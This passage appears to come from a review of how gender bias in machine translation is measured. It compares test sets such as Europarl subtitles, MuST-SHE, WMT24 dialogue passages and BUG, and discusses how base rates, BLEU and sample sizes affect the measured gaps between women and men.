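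The verb count is much better evidence than the BLEU score, but it covers only one woman, so the Hebrew test doesn't show how well the system would have translated a male comedian. Moryossef and colleagues also tested Google Translate on the French sets from Europarl, where it scored 39.33 for men and 39.02 for women, and 39.95 for both with the added words. That comparison includes both genders but uses only BLEU, so it has the same weakness as the original study.

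### Taking out the sentences without gender

One partial remedy is to score the affected sentences separately. Elaraby, Tawfik and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Aware Spoken Language Translation Applied to English-Arabic*, tested translation on 1,300 subtitles. Grammatical rules picked out 300 whose Arabic translation should depend on the gender of the speaker or listener. These went to a model trained to use gender labels, and the other 1,000 went to the ordinary model. BLEU rose by 2.14 points on the 300 sentences, from 20.04 to 22.18, but by only 0.58 points on the whole set, from 20.49 to 21.07, because the other 1,000 translations did not change.

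Bentivogli and colleagues later criticised this study for relying on the score for all 1,300 sentences and for ignoring differences between women and men. The first criticism is a little unfair, since the paper reports both scores. The second is correct and matters more, because the 2.14 points could have come entirely from better translations for men.

Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2021), in *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0*, isolated the effect of gender on BLEU scores. Professional linguists reviewed tens of thousands of Arabic subtitles and rewrote every sentence that showed the gender of the speaker or listener, changing only the words that had to change. Each sentence then had a masculine and a feminine reference. Alhafni and colleagues translated the English once with Google Translate and scored that output against both references. Because the references differed only in their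 gender-marked words, differences in style or difficulty could not affect the comparison.

The output scored 13.5 against the masculine references and 11.0 against the feminine ones, a difference of 2.5 points. But 46% of the 80,326 sentences had no gender-marked word for the speaker or listener, and these scored 14.0 against both. Without them, the difference was 4.5 points. In the sentences that marked the gender of both people, it was 6.2. All three differences come from the same translations and vary because the scores include different amounts of irrelevant text. Bentivogli and colleagues used a similar pair of references for MuST-SHE, a set of selected talk segments designed to solve both problems.

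### A thousand cases from 12,000 sentences

Gender-marked words are scarce even when the references are better, as the first version of the Arabic corpus shows. Habash, Bouamor and Chung (2019), in *Automatic Gender Identification and Reinflection in Arabic*, started from subtitles whose English side contains "I", "me", "my", "mine" or "myself" and no form of "you". Native speakers labelled 11,240 of them by whether the Arabic showed the speaker's gender. Only 998 (8.9%) did, of which 636 were masculine and 362 feminine.

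The reason is that Arabic often doesn't mark the speaker's gender. The word for "I" has one form, and so do first-person verbs in the past and present, such as "I wrote". Gender shows mainly in adjectives and in nouns for people, so "I'm rich" is a usable case but "He shot at me!" isn't. Habash and colleagues examined 50 gendered sentences, and 48 had this simple "I am" structure. Rather than guess, the annotators also treated first names as neutral, and they labelled "That's my wife" neutral because a woman can also have a wife.

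The test portion of the corpus has 2,448 sentences. According to Savoldi and colleagues, about 200 (8.2%) of its English sentences need gender agreement in Arabic. At that rate, a test with 1,000 usable cases would take about 12,000 sentences. The full corpus fits this estimate, with 998 cases in 11,240 sentences.

This figure applies only to sentences already selected for containing "I". The subtitle collection contains 29.8 million English–Arabic pairs, of which 5.7 million have a first-person singular pronoun and no "you". If 8.9% of those show the speaker's gender, they make up 1.7% of all subtitles, and finding 1,000 of them would take almost 60,000 randomly chosen subtitles. Sentences that contain both "I" and "you" would add some more.

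Cases that depend on the listener are much more common in Arabic, because "you" affects verbs as well. In the later corpus, which includes sentences with "you", 30% of 58,035 sentences showed only the listener's gender and 5.3% only the speaker's. Elaraby and colleagues checked 1,000 random subtitles by hand and found 46.9% and 3.1%. Their listener share is surprisingly high, since they didn't search for "you" first. Spelling may explain part of the difference. Arabic text usually leaves out short vowels, so "What's your name?" looks the same whether the listener is a woman or a man, and Alhafni and colleagues counted such sentences as neutral. Anyone testing synthetic speech would have to count them as gendered, because the vowels are audible.

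The number of cases limits how small a gender gap a test can detect. Suppose a corpus contains 200 usable cases, 100 spoken by women and 100 by men, and the system gets about half of each group right. The standard error of the difference between the two accuracies is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100, which is 0.071. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 14 percentage points. A measured gap of 10 points in favor of men would be compatible with anything from a 24-point advantage for men to a 4-point advantage for women.

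With 1,000 cases, the margin shrinks to about 6 points. A margin of 5 points would require about 1,540 cases, or almost 19,000 sentences if cases occur as often as in the Arabic test set. Comparing two systems, or analyzing adjectives and nouns separately, would require even more cases.

Rewriting the references helps here too. Habash and colleagues already had each gendered sentence in both forms, so they could use all 200 English sentences for both genders without dividing them. However, a system that gives a single translation of "I'm rich" can match only one of the two references. The result shows which gender the system chooses by default, but not whether it would use information about the speaker if it had any.

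In April 2019, Google Translate defaulted strongly to the masculine. A program that Habash and colleagues had trained to recognise the speaker's gender found about ten masculine sentences in the output for every feminine one. The program makes mistakes, but hardly enough to produce that ratio. The same output scored 11.91 BLEU against the masculine references and 11.18 against the feminine ones, a difference of 0.7 points that would be easy to dismiss on its own.

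### Errors at their real frequency

These corpora still have advantages over WinoMT. Europarl has real speakers whose gender is recorded outside the text, so researchers can test whether a system uses information that the sentence doesn't contain. People also chose the topics and grammar for their own purposes. The gender-marked word may be an adjective in a budget speech or an insult in a film, and nobody picked it because of an occupational stereotype.

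These corpora also have real base rates, from which one can work out how often readers would encounter an error. Women account for 32% to 33% of the sentences in each of the ten Europarl data sets that Vanmassenhove and colleagues used, slightly more than the 30% that Savoldi and colleagues cite. A system that made every speaker masculine would get the gender wrong in 362 of the 11,240 first-person subtitles, or 3.2%. The same system would be wrong half the time on a test that contained only gendered sentences, split equally between women and men.

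Both figures are correct. The lower one reflects what someone reading the subtitles of many films would encounter, and it is a fair objection to treating a balanced test as a measure of everyday error rates. But it averages in men, for whom this system makes no errors. If a woman's sentences resembled the subtitles, the system would translate her as a man in about one of every 11 sentences she spoke about herself. Those would be all the sentences in which Arabic showed her gender.

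A base rate is also specific to its corpus. In the subset of Europarl that Rabinovich and colleagues prepared, women spoke 31% of the English sentences with French translations and 38% of those with German translations. Members of parliament aged 50 to 60 produced 44% of the English–French sentences that Vanmassenhove and colleagues analysed. Screenwriters write film dialogue, so the ratio of men to women in subtitles reflects films rather than conversation.

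### Dialogue written for a test

Isolated subtitles also lack the narration that, in a novel, often reveals who is speaking and to whom. *WMT24 Test Suite* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2024) presents a challenge set of English passages that imitate dialogue with such narration. The set was a contribution to the 2024 round of WMT, an annual conference where organisers compare translation systems on shared texts. Systems translate the passages into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic. Each passage contains adjectives that describe the speaker or the listener, and a program looks up the gender of the translated adjectives in dictionaries.

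The simplest passages have the form "I think I'm courageous," I said, with or without an adverb such as "suavely" or "gently". Because the speaker's gender is ambiguous in the source, the table shows the share of Czech adjectives that are masculine, out of those with a masculine or feminine form, instead of accuracy. CUNI-MH is a research system from Charles University in Prague, and the two ONLINE systems are commercial services whose names the organisers withhold.

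| System | No adverb | Masculine adverb | Feminine adverb |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUNI-MH | 29.7% | 62.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 80.7% | 99.2% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 100.0% | 88.4% |
| ONLINE-B | 90.8% | 90.6% | 88.8% |
| ONLINE-A | 2.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

This design includes the control that the "pretty doctor" experiment lacked. For the first three systems, masculine and feminine adverbs shifted the output in opposite directions relative to the version with no adverb, so adding a word can't by itself explain the result. The difference between the two kinds of adverb exceeded 10 percentage points for 14 of 20 systems in Czech, 8 of 14 in Icelandic and 6 of 16 in Spanish. However, the passages use only three adverbs of each kind, so a few unusual words could strongly affect these numbers.

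Translation systems do not always default to the masculine. ONLINE-A made almost every speaker a woman in Czech, while in Spanish it made 91% of them men. The adverbs barely affected its choice of gender, so a test of stereotypes alone would have rated it among the best systems.

Other passages give the speaker a stereotyped description and then reveal the speaker's gender. For example, a "chaste secretary" talks to a "handsome analyst", and the narrator adds "she said" or "he said". GPT-4 chose the right Spanish adjective 99.0% of the time when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and 52.7% of the time when it didn't. For the worst commercial service, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 41.4%. About half the systems had this weakness. The 2024 models are long out of date, but the error is serious because the pronoun right next to the quotation gives the speaker's gender. The test can't separate the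 effect of "chaste" from that of "secretary", since every description combines a stereotyped adjective with a matching occupation.

Dawkins and colleagues also found an error unrelated to occupations. In some passages, a man tells someone "I think you're polite", and only the next sentence shows that the listener is also a man. In Spanish, the model Command R+ was right 99.1% of the time when the two people had different genders and 79.7% when they had the same one. Its translations seem to favor different genders for the speaker and listener. A commercial service had the opposite tendency, with 62.5% for different genders and 82.7% for the same one. Either tendency can harm women and men equally, so the gender gap wouldn't necessarily detect it, and tests with one person per sentence would miss it.

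The accuracy figures leave out adjectives with a neutral form. *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (2025), by the same three researchers, counts these adjectives in the same translations. Even where the source revealed the person's gender, an average of 39% of the adjectives in Spanish were neutral, compared with 19% in Czech and Icelandic. Most of the neutral adjectives were ordinary words that have the same form for everyone. In Icelandic, the share ranged from 13% to 36% depending on the system, so the systems' accuracies are based on somewhat different sets of adjectives. A system that preferred neutral words would also have fewer opportunities to make a mistake.

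The researchers then compared passages that reveal a person's gender with nearly identical ones that don't. Where "I" or "you" left the gender open, no system's share of neutral translations changed by more than 3 percentage points. But a few systems reacted to a narrator's "they said". Claude 3.5's share of neutral forms in Icelandic rose from 22% to 40%, mostly because it added an optional ending in brackets. It hardly ever did the same in Spanish or Czech, although both languages allow it.

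These passages all come from a few templates, in which people smile, laugh back and exchange remarks containing adjectives. Dawkins and colleagues acknowledge that real literary dialogue is far more varied. They propose searching for real passages with the features that caused trouble here, such as an adjective that appears before the reader knows whom it describes.

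## MuST-SHE: selected talk segments with gender-swapped references

Bentivogli and colleagues had already made such a search in 2020. They looked through TED talks, short public lectures with published translations, and kept only segments in which the translation has to mark someone's gender. They intended the resulting natural test set, MuST-SHE, to avoid both the artificial sentences of WinoMT and the scarcity of usable cases in parliamentary debates and subtitles.

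### The argument of 2020

Bentivogli and colleagues wrote that challenge sets offer "a limited perspective on the extent of the phenomenon" and "may force unreliable conclusions". They reasoned that sentences with so little variety create a constrained environment, which can itself bias the results. They also argued that conversational corpora don't allow extensive or targeted evaluation, because gender-marked words are scarce in them and BLEU can't score those words separately. A good test would therefore need varied natural sentences, equal numbers of feminine and masculine cases, and a way to separate gender from the rest of translation quality.

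The experiments by Bentivogli and colleagues test only the premise about BLEU. The premise about scarcity rests on their reading of three earlier studies, and the counts from Arabic subtitles support it. The third premise is that challenge sets cover little of language and lead to unreliable conclusions. Anyone who reads WinoMT can see that it covers little of language. The claim about unreliable conclusions is empirical, but the paper assumes it, since none of the systems were run on a challenge set. To support it, they would have needed to show that the same systems look different on challenge sets and natural text, and that the challenge sets give the misleading picture. They also assumed that selecting and balancing natural sentences causes no distortion of its own.

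### From TED talks to a thousand segments

Bentivogli and colleagues built MuST-SHE from MuST-C, a large collection of TED talks with audio, English transcripts and translations. They first read 2,500 sentence pairs to see how gender appears, then turned the agreement rules of French and Italian into search patterns. To catch more kinds of words, they added 50 adjectives per language that describe people and a list of more than 1,000 English occupations from US labour statistics. Occupations therefore helped shape MuST-SHE, though they don't define it as they define WinoMT.

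People checked every match, removed the false ones and chose segments so that feminine and masculine forms were nearly equal in number. The first version had 1,062 segments for Italian and 1,074 for French, from 273 speakers. The research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK) maintains the corpus, and its release page, *MuST-SHE*, now lists 3,367 segments from 295 speakers, including 1,164 for Spanish.

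Each segment belongs to one of two categories. In Category 1, speakers talk about themselves in words that don't show their gender. "I was born and brought up in Mumbai" is *Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai* if a woman says it. In Category 2, the words show the gender of the person described. In "She'd get together with two of her dearest friends, these older women", the word "women" shows that "friends" should be *amiche* rather than *amici*. In about half of the Category 2 segments, the speaker's gender differs from that of the person described. A system that gave everyone the speaker's gender would get these wrong, so the set can detect a shortcut similar to the one that Saunders and colleagues found in WinoMT.

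According to FBK's *Annotation of MuST-C talks with speakers' gender information*, annotators took the correct answers for Category 1 from the pronouns in each speaker's public TED profile, even though the category is usually described as "known from the voice." FBK adds that pronouns don't directly reveal a person's gender identity. They show which forms the speaker accepts in English and most likely wants in a translation. The speaker's voice is only evidence about those forms and can be misleading.

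### A second reference with the wrong gender

For every segment, a linguist also wrote a gender-swapped reference, a copy of the correct translation with only the gender-marked words changed. The Italian sentence about Mumbai becomes *Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai*. In the French one, only *née* changes, to *né*, because its phrase for "brought up", *j'ai grandi*, is not marked for gender. A second linguist independently wrote the swapped references, and the two versions differed in about 11% of cases, all because of oversights.

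A program can then score one translation against both references. Only gender-marked words can cause a difference between the two BLEU scores, as in the later comparison with Arabic subtitles. Instead of computing BLEU, the program can also count how many annotated words appear in the output in the correct form and how many in the wrong form.

Bentivogli and colleagues compared three speech translation systems. The end-to-end system translated audio directly into text. The cascade first transcribed the speech and then translated the transcript, so its translation step had no access to the speaker's voice. The third system was the same cascade with a tag indicating the speaker's gender. These are the Italian results, with word counts as percentages of all annotated words.

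| System | BLEU, correct | BLEU, swapped | BLEU difference | Words correct | Words wrong | Word difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 21.5 | 19.7 | 1.8 | 43.3 | 16.4 | 26.9 |
| Cascade | 24.1 | 22.4 | 1.8 | 41.1 | 17.5 | 23.6 |
| Cascade with tag | 23.8 | 20.9 | 2.9 | 48.0 | 10.4 | 37.6 |

The tagged cascade scored 0.3 BLEU points lower than the plain one, so ordinary BLEU doesn't show that the tag helped. The difference between the scores on the two references does, because it rose from 1.8 to 2.9. This is good evidence for the premise about BLEU. But even this difference couldn't distinguish the end-to-end system from the plain cascade, although the end-to-end system was 3.3 points ahead by the word counts. BLEU is still a coarse measure of gender translation here because only about 2,000 of the 30,000 words in the references carry a gender mark, even though every segment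 contains one.

### The words that nobody scored

The end-to-end system produced 43.3% of the annotated Italian words in the correct gender form and 16.4% in the wrong one. The remaining 40.3% appeared in neither form, because the system chose another word, left the word out or mistranslated the passage. Gender can be scored only for the 59.7% that appeared in one of the two forms, and 72.5% of those were correct (43.3 / 59.7).

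The choice between these two figures can decide which system looks better. In French, the plain cascade got 49.6% of the annotated words right and 20.5% wrong, and the end-to-end system got 46.0% right and 19.0% wrong. Both systems were right on 70.8% of the words that can be scored, and the cascade got more right overall because it produced more of the annotated words. Bentivogli and colleagues used the overall percentages to conclude that the end-to-end system handled gender worse in French.

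Later work on MuST-SHE reports the two parts, coverage and gender accuracy, separately, following Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*. Coverage is the share of annotated words that the system produced in either gender, here 59.7%. Gender accuracy is the share of those words that are in the correct gender, here 72.5%. An accuracy below 50% means the system picks the wrong gender more often than the right one, which Gaido and colleagues treat as a sign of particularly strong bias.

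The unscored words would be a serious problem if systems treated them differently from the scored ones. In *Under the Morphosyntactic Lens*, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2022) had linguists read more than 5,000 unscored words in the output of two newer systems. The results agreed with the automatic scores about which system handled gender better. But the linguists found many neutral rewordings. For "I felt really good", the reference has *Je me suis senti vraiment bien*, with a masculine participle, and one system wrote *Je me sentais vraiment bien*, which is the same whatever the speaker's gender. This is a good translation, but it doesn't count towards the score. Verbs made up most of these cases, and coverage of verbs was as low as 32%.

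The program also looks for words without checking whom they describe, so a French *une* that it finds may belong to a different noun from the annotated one. For this reason, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) leaves articles out of its analysis, although they make up about a fifth of the annotated words.

### What a system does with a voice

In 2020 the systems differed most clearly in Category 1. The table shows the Italian results, again as percentages of all annotated words.

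| System | Women, correct | Women, wrong | Men, correct | Men, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 26.7 | 27.2 | 46.3 | 6.8 |
| Cascade | 15.9 | 34.5 | 40.0 | 12.0 |
| Cascade with tag | 43.0 | 10.4 | 48.5 | 2.9 |

When women spoke about themselves, the plain cascade produced twice as many wrong gender forms as correct ones. Its translation component received only the transcript, which left the speaker's gender ambiguous, so the result measures which gender the system defaults to.

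The same numbers show how much the voice changed the output. The plain cascade used feminine forms for 31.5% of the scored words when the speaker was a woman and 23.1% when the speaker was a man. That 8-point difference can't come from the voice, so it is either chance or a result of women and men talking about somewhat different things. For the end-to-end system, the shares were 49.5% and 12.8%, a difference of 37 points. That system must have used the sound of the voice, though far less reliably than the other cascade used its tag.

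The ranking reversed in Category 2, where the words revealed the gender. For feminine forms, the cascade had 48.9% correct and 15.7% wrong, while the end-to-end system had 40.6% correct and 20.5% wrong. Bentivogli and colleagues attributed this to the cascade's much larger training data. The overall score therefore averaged two opposite results, and anyone choosing between the systems would need to know how often speakers talk about themselves.

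### How natural the segments are

The sentences in MuST-SHE are natural in the sense that people said them for their own reasons, not to make a translation system fail. But TED talks are prepared lectures, usually by experts, so they are unlike conversations or letters. Savoldi and colleagues note in the 2022 study that this is why education and job titles come up often.

Selecting segments makes the set less like ordinary text. The search finds only the constructions its designers thought of. It also requires a gender-marked word in the human translation, which excludes sentences that the translator worded neutrally and makes gender look harder to avoid than it is.

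*Test Suites Task* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 70% of the speakers in MuST-C use "he", so balancing women and men in MuST-SHE changes the base rates. Among scored Italian words in Category 1, the plain cascade of 2020 was right for 31.5% of women's words and 76.9% of men's. Its accuracy would be 54% with equal numbers of each, but 63% if 70% of the words came from men, as in the full collection. As with the subtitles, the second figure is closer to what a viewer of many talks would see, but calculating it requires information about who speaks that MuST-SHE doesn't contain.

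The segments also lack the rest of the talk. In one talk, a woman says she decided to visit a manager, and only later calls the manager "he". The word "manager" has a single correct translation only if the test includes that later pronoun.

### Occupations, stereotypes and parts of speech

A year after MuST-SHE appeared, Savoldi and colleagues compared the two kinds of data in a survey. Four of the five had also worked on MuST-SHE. They wrote that challenge sets can measure both under-representation and stereotyping in a controlled way, but cover few phenomena and are easy to overfit. Natural sets show whether realistic translations under-represent women and whether systems serve some speakers worse. But they concede that natural sets treat all gender-marked words equally, so they can't show whether a system is spreading stereotypes. In MuST-SHE, a nurse wrongly translated as a man and a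 participle wrongly given a masculine ending each count as one wrong word.

Adding stereotype labels wouldn't easily solve this. The Italian part has 346 annotated nouns, of which roughly 240 are occupations if the share is about 70%, as in the whole corpus. Dividing those by gender and by stereotype would give four groups of 60 at best. With accuracies near 50%, the margin of error on a difference between two such groups is about 18 points, and any unscored words would widen it.

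The 2022 study by Savoldi and colleagues labelled all 6,031 annotated words by part of speech. The table shows one system's gender accuracy, in percent, for feminine and masculine forms.

| Language | Nouns, F | Nouns, M | Verbs, F | Verbs, M | Descriptive adjectives, F | Descriptive adjectives, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.1 | 89.0 | 44.4 | 93.8 | 57.4 | 80.0 |
| French | 16.4 | 93.5 | 51.3 | 79.8 | 50.6 | 78.6 |
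| Italian | 28.6 | 92.2 | 63.7 | 83.7 | 62.0 | 76.7 |

Nouns have by far the highest error rate, and most of them are occupations. This partly justifies WinoMT's focus on occupations, since the same kind of word is also the most error-prone in real talks. It also means that a score based only on occupations would exaggerate the error rate over all gender-marked words. But the figures pool both categories, so they can't show how many of the noun errors come from stereotypes and how many from sentences that leave the gender open.

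The linguists also marked groups of words that must agree in gender, such as an article, a noun and its adjective. The systems almost never mixed genders within a group. When they got a woman's gender wrong, they usually made the whole phrase masculine, so the grammar gives the reader no hint of the mistake.

Systems that translated better overall were not always better at feminine forms. For Spanish, a large system trained on much more data scored 34.1 BLEU and a small character-level system scored 26.5, but both had a feminine accuracy of 52.8%.

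### Two hundred segments in German

Savoldi and colleagues collected 200 segments for the German extension in *Test Suites Task* and tested 11 text translation systems, including GPT-4. Only 46 segments belong to Category 1, because German does not mark gender on verbs or on adjectives like "good" in "I am good". The table shows the range of gender accuracy across the systems.

| Category | Feminine | Masculine |
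|---|---|---|
| 1, speaker's gender not in the text | 10.5–50.0% | 84.0–100% |
| 2, gender revealed by the text | 81.3–87.4% | 74.6–81.3% |

The systems were slightly more accurate on feminine forms than on masculine ones when the text contained a gender cue (Category 2), but they used masculine forms for most speakers when it didn't. The overall accuracies, all between 74% and 80%, don't show this difference because they depend mostly on Category 2.

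These percentages are based on few words. Category 1 has 35 feminine words, and GPT-4's 10.5% is consistent with 2 correct out of 19 scored. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 33%, which is narrow enough to establish a masculine default but too wide to rank GPT-4 against a system that scores 25%.

A year later, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *FBK@IWSLT Test Suites Task*, added the audio and tested 13 speech systems, all cascades. Feminine accuracy in Category 1 was higher, between 39% and 68%, but the best result again corresponds to only 15 of 22 words. Savoldi and colleagues acknowledge that even equal scores on such a small set couldn't show that a system is unbiased. Rudinger and colleagues had given the same warning about sentences written for testing, and it applies to natural text too.

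### Newer speech systems hear less

The 2020 results suggested that direct translation from audio would help women, because the voice would reach the translation component. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, found that this depends on the model's design. They tested an older end-to-end model and two newer ones that connect a speech component to an existing text translation model. The table gives averages over Spanish, French and Italian for segments in which speakers talk about themselves. COMET is a trained program that scores overall translation quality.

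| Model | COMET | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older end-to-end | 74.8 | 78.5% | 92.3% |
| ZeroSwot | 83.9 | 50.7% | 74.9% |
| SeamlessM4T | 80.4 | 14.3% | 90.3% |

The newer models translate better but misgender far more women. To find out why, Fucci and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the speaker's gender from each model's internal representation of the speech. Its predictions were very accurate for the older model and little better than chance for the others. Much of the gender information was lost in the adapter, the part that converts speech into a form the text model can process. SeamlessM4T therefore behaves much like a cascade, even though it receives the audio.

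Conti and colleagues studied how the older model uses the speaker's voice by masking small pieces of the recording until the gender in the translation flipped. The most important piece was often the word "I", which has no gender in writing but carries the sound of the speaker. The model relied mainly on the frequencies that distinguish vowels rather than on the pitch of the voice. In Italian, masking flipped 52% of the feminine forms and 21% of the masculine ones, as one would expect if the model defaults to the masculine and needs evidence to choose a feminine form.

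A high score in Category 1 is not clearly desirable, because a system can earn it by guessing gender from the speaker's voice. Conti and colleagues don't recommend this, since it could harm people whose voices don't fit expectations. A system that asked the speaker or used neutral wording would treat those people better, but the neutral wording would go unscored.

Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, used the swapped references to test programs that score translation quality. They built 1,612 pairs of a correct and a wrong translation and checked which one each program scored higher. BLASER, which receives the audio, scored the correct one higher in about 52% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. SpeechQE, which also receives the audio, did so in 31% to 37%, though ties counted as failures. A developer who relied on these programs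 would not notice if a speech system began to misgender its users.

### Tagging every person: gENder-IT and ConGA

While MuST-SHE annotates words in the translation, *gENder-IT* (Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2021) annotates the people mentioned in the English source, using 694 sentences from MuST-SHE's Italian part. It tags every noun or pronoun for a person as feminine, masculine or ambiguous, except words like "mother" that already indicate gender. Because its sentences are natural, it is a selected natural test set in the sense used here, although Vanmassenhove and Monti call it a challenge set.

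Vanmassenhove and Monti split the segments into single sentences, and 65% of the 950 tags were ambiguous. For "So I one day decided to pay a visit to the manager", they accept both *direttore* and *direttrice*. The German extension of MuST-SHE has nearly the same sentence, but the segment later calls the manager "he", so only the masculine is correct. Ambiguity in the English doesn't always affect the Italian. "Why did I send her home?" can be translated without marking the speaker's gender, and only 148 of the 694 sentences required more than one translation.

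For ConGA, Rescigno and colleagues retagged these sentences under stricter guidelines. They also tagged Italian translations by mBART and TowerInstruct, two of the models that Manna and colleagues had tested on WinoMT. A number on each tag links a person in the English to the Italian words for that person. Under the guidelines, Italian words without a gender mark stay untagged, so a neutral translation is no longer confused with a missing one. The table gives the number of people whose gender the Italian showed.

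| English source | Italian translation | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Woman | Masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Man | Masculine | 173 | 165 |
| Man | Feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Ambiguous | Masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous | Feminine | 35 | 29 |

The models look much worse at preserving gender in the published summary scores than in these counts. TowerInstruct's feminine recall is 35.4% because the calculation divides by all 294 feminine tags in the English, many of which are pronouns that Italian normally drops. Its masculine precision is 31.8%, partly because masculine forms for people of ambiguous gender count against it, although Rescigno and colleagues say these aren't errors. When the English showed that someone was a woman and the Italian marked her gender, TowerInstruct was right 93% of the time.

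On WinoMT, TowerInstruct was right for only 52.0% of women. Part of the difference arises because WinoMT counts an undetected gender as an error, but excluding those cases would raise the figure to about 60% at most. The talks probably also contain easier cues. But for ambiguous people, masculine forms were more common in the talks (86%) than in WinoMT (75%). Some of these forms are ordinary Italian usage for a group of unknown or mixed gender, as when both models describe several police interrogators as *convinti* (convinced). ConGA counts such plurals as masculine by design, so its 86% reflects both the models' own default and a convention that many Italian writers follow.

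## BUG: real sentences found by grammatical pattern

MuST-SHE has too few occupation words to measure stereotyping well, partly because people had to check every segment. Levy and colleagues avoided this limit by using a program to find and label sentences. Their data set, BUG, contains 108,419 sentences, about 28 times as many as WinoMT.

### From test sentence to search pattern

Levy and colleagues started from the sentences written for Winogender and WinoBias and looked at how the grammar connects an occupation to a pronoun. They turned these structures into search patterns and added variations, for a total of 14. One pattern requires a noun, a relative clause that describes it, and "himself" or "herself" as the object of the verb in that clause. It matches any sentence containing a phrase such as "an officer who distinguished himself."

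SPIKE, a search engine that can look for grammatical structures as well as words, found sentences that matched the patterns. Wikipedia supplied 80,045 sentences, abstracts in the medical database PubMed supplied 24,307, and research papers on Covid-19 supplied 4,067. A filter kept only sentences with one of 183 occupations from a US census list, to remove nouns that don't refer to people and nouns like "princess" that already show gender.

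The program also assigned the labels, taking the person's gender from the pronoun and the stereotype from 2015 US occupation statistics. About 76% of police officers were men, so a "cop" referred to as "she" goes against the stereotype.

BUG is far more varied than WinoMT, with about 59 times as many different words (110,544). But it has the same focus, because its patterns came from WinoMT's sentences. Every example pairs an occupation with a third-person pronoun, so BUG can't be used to test how a system translates sentences in which people talk about themselves.

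Levy and colleagues published three versions.

| Version | Sentences | Masculine | Feminine | Fits stereotype | Goes against it | Neutral occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BUG | 108,419 | 82,270 | 26,149 | 54,009 | 29,877 | 24,533 |
| Balanced BUG | 25,844 | 12,922 | 12,922 | 12,922 | 12,922 | 0 |
| Gold BUG | 1,720 | 1,337 | 383 | 865 | 420 | 435 |

Balanced BUG is a random selection with equal numbers of women and men, and equal numbers of cases that fit and contradict the stereotype. Gold BUG contains sentences checked by 17 people. After bug fixes, the files available for download are slightly smaller, with 105,687 sentences in the full set, 25,504 in Balanced BUG and 1,717 in Gold BUG (Levy et al., 2021, *A Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*).

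The full BUG set is large enough to almost rule out chance as an explanation for a gender gap. If a system gets about half the cases right, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy between women and men is 0.7 percentage points on the full set and almost 6 on Gold BUG.

Levy and colleagues also wanted BUG to be large enough to train systems. They further trained SpanBERT, a coreference program, on the sentences that go against a stereotype. Its stereotype gap on Gold BUG fell from 6.0 to 2.9, and its accuracy fell from 65.1% to 64.1%. The training and test sentences came from the same 14 patterns, so the improvement might be smaller on other text.

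### A higher score with the same gaps

Levy and colleagues used the WinoMT scoring procedure to test three publicly available translation systems, Opus-MT, mBART50 and M2M-100, in eight languages. Average accuracy was 69.9% on BUG, compared with 47.6% in Stanovsky and colleagues' earlier work on WinoMT, whose sentences were written for the test. Levy and colleagues describe the gender and stereotype gaps as similar in the two studies, and the published tables roughly support this. The average gender gap is 34.0 on BUG and 28.7 on WinoMT, and the average stereotype gap is 17.8 on BUG and 18.3 on WinoMT.

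Levy and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to base rates. BUG has about three masculine cases for every feminine one, and about two that fit a stereotype for every one that doesn't. Suppose a system gets the gender right for 90% of men and 50% of women, and every error switches to the other gender.

| Score | 100 men, 100 women | 300 men, 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy for men minus accuracy for women | 40 points | 40 points |
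| F1 for men minus F1 for women | 12.5 points | 31.5 points |

Suppose a system gets 90% of cases about men right and 50% of cases about women. With 100 cases of each, it gets 90 + 50 = 140 of 200 right, or 70%. With 300 cases about men and 100 about women, it gets 270 + 50 = 320 of 400 right, or 80%. Overall accuracy rises by 10 points although the system hasn't changed, and the difference between its accuracy for men and for women stays at 40 points.

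The last row is a problem for the claim about similar gaps, because the published gender gaps are differences in F1, and F1 depends on base rates. In the example, the number of men translated as women rises from 10 to 30, so feminine precision drops and the F1 gap more than doubles. Similar F1 gaps on two tests with different base rates therefore don't show that systems behaved similarly on both.

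An accuracy of 69.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that assigned masculine gender to everyone would score 75.9% on BUG. That is higher than 19 of the 24 published results. The same program would score 47% on WinoMT, just below the average.

Whether BUG's distribution is closer to real use, as Levy and colleagues believe, depends on what people translate. The ratio of men to women is 3.9 to 1 in its Wikipedia sentences and 1.9 to 1 in its PubMed sentences, and few people translate only encyclopedias and medical research.

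### How much base rates explain

The comparison between 69.9% and 47.6% can't isolate the effect of base rates, because almost everything else changed too. Levy and colleagues tested none of the systems that Stanovsky and colleagues had used. They also replaced French with Czech, the language in which all three of their systems were most accurate, but leaving out both languages only reduces the difference from 22 to 21 points. WinoMT's 240 neutral sentences, which BUG lacks, could account for about 3 more points.

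The larger share of men can't fully explain the rise in accuracy for some languages. A program that translated everyone as masculine would benefit most from the extra men, and it would gain 29 points. In Russian, average accuracy rose by 32 points, from 37.9% to 70.3%. Newer systems, or better tools for reading Russian word endings, may also have contributed.

Testing the same systems on both sets of sentences is more informative. *The power of Prompts* (Sant, Escolano and colleagues, 2024) does this for Spanish and Catalan, using WinoMT and Gold BUG, which is 78% masculine. The table gives the Catalan results. NLLB-200 and M2M-100 are translation systems from Meta, and the "bias prompt" is the paper's set of instructions and examples meant to make the chat model reason about gender before translating.

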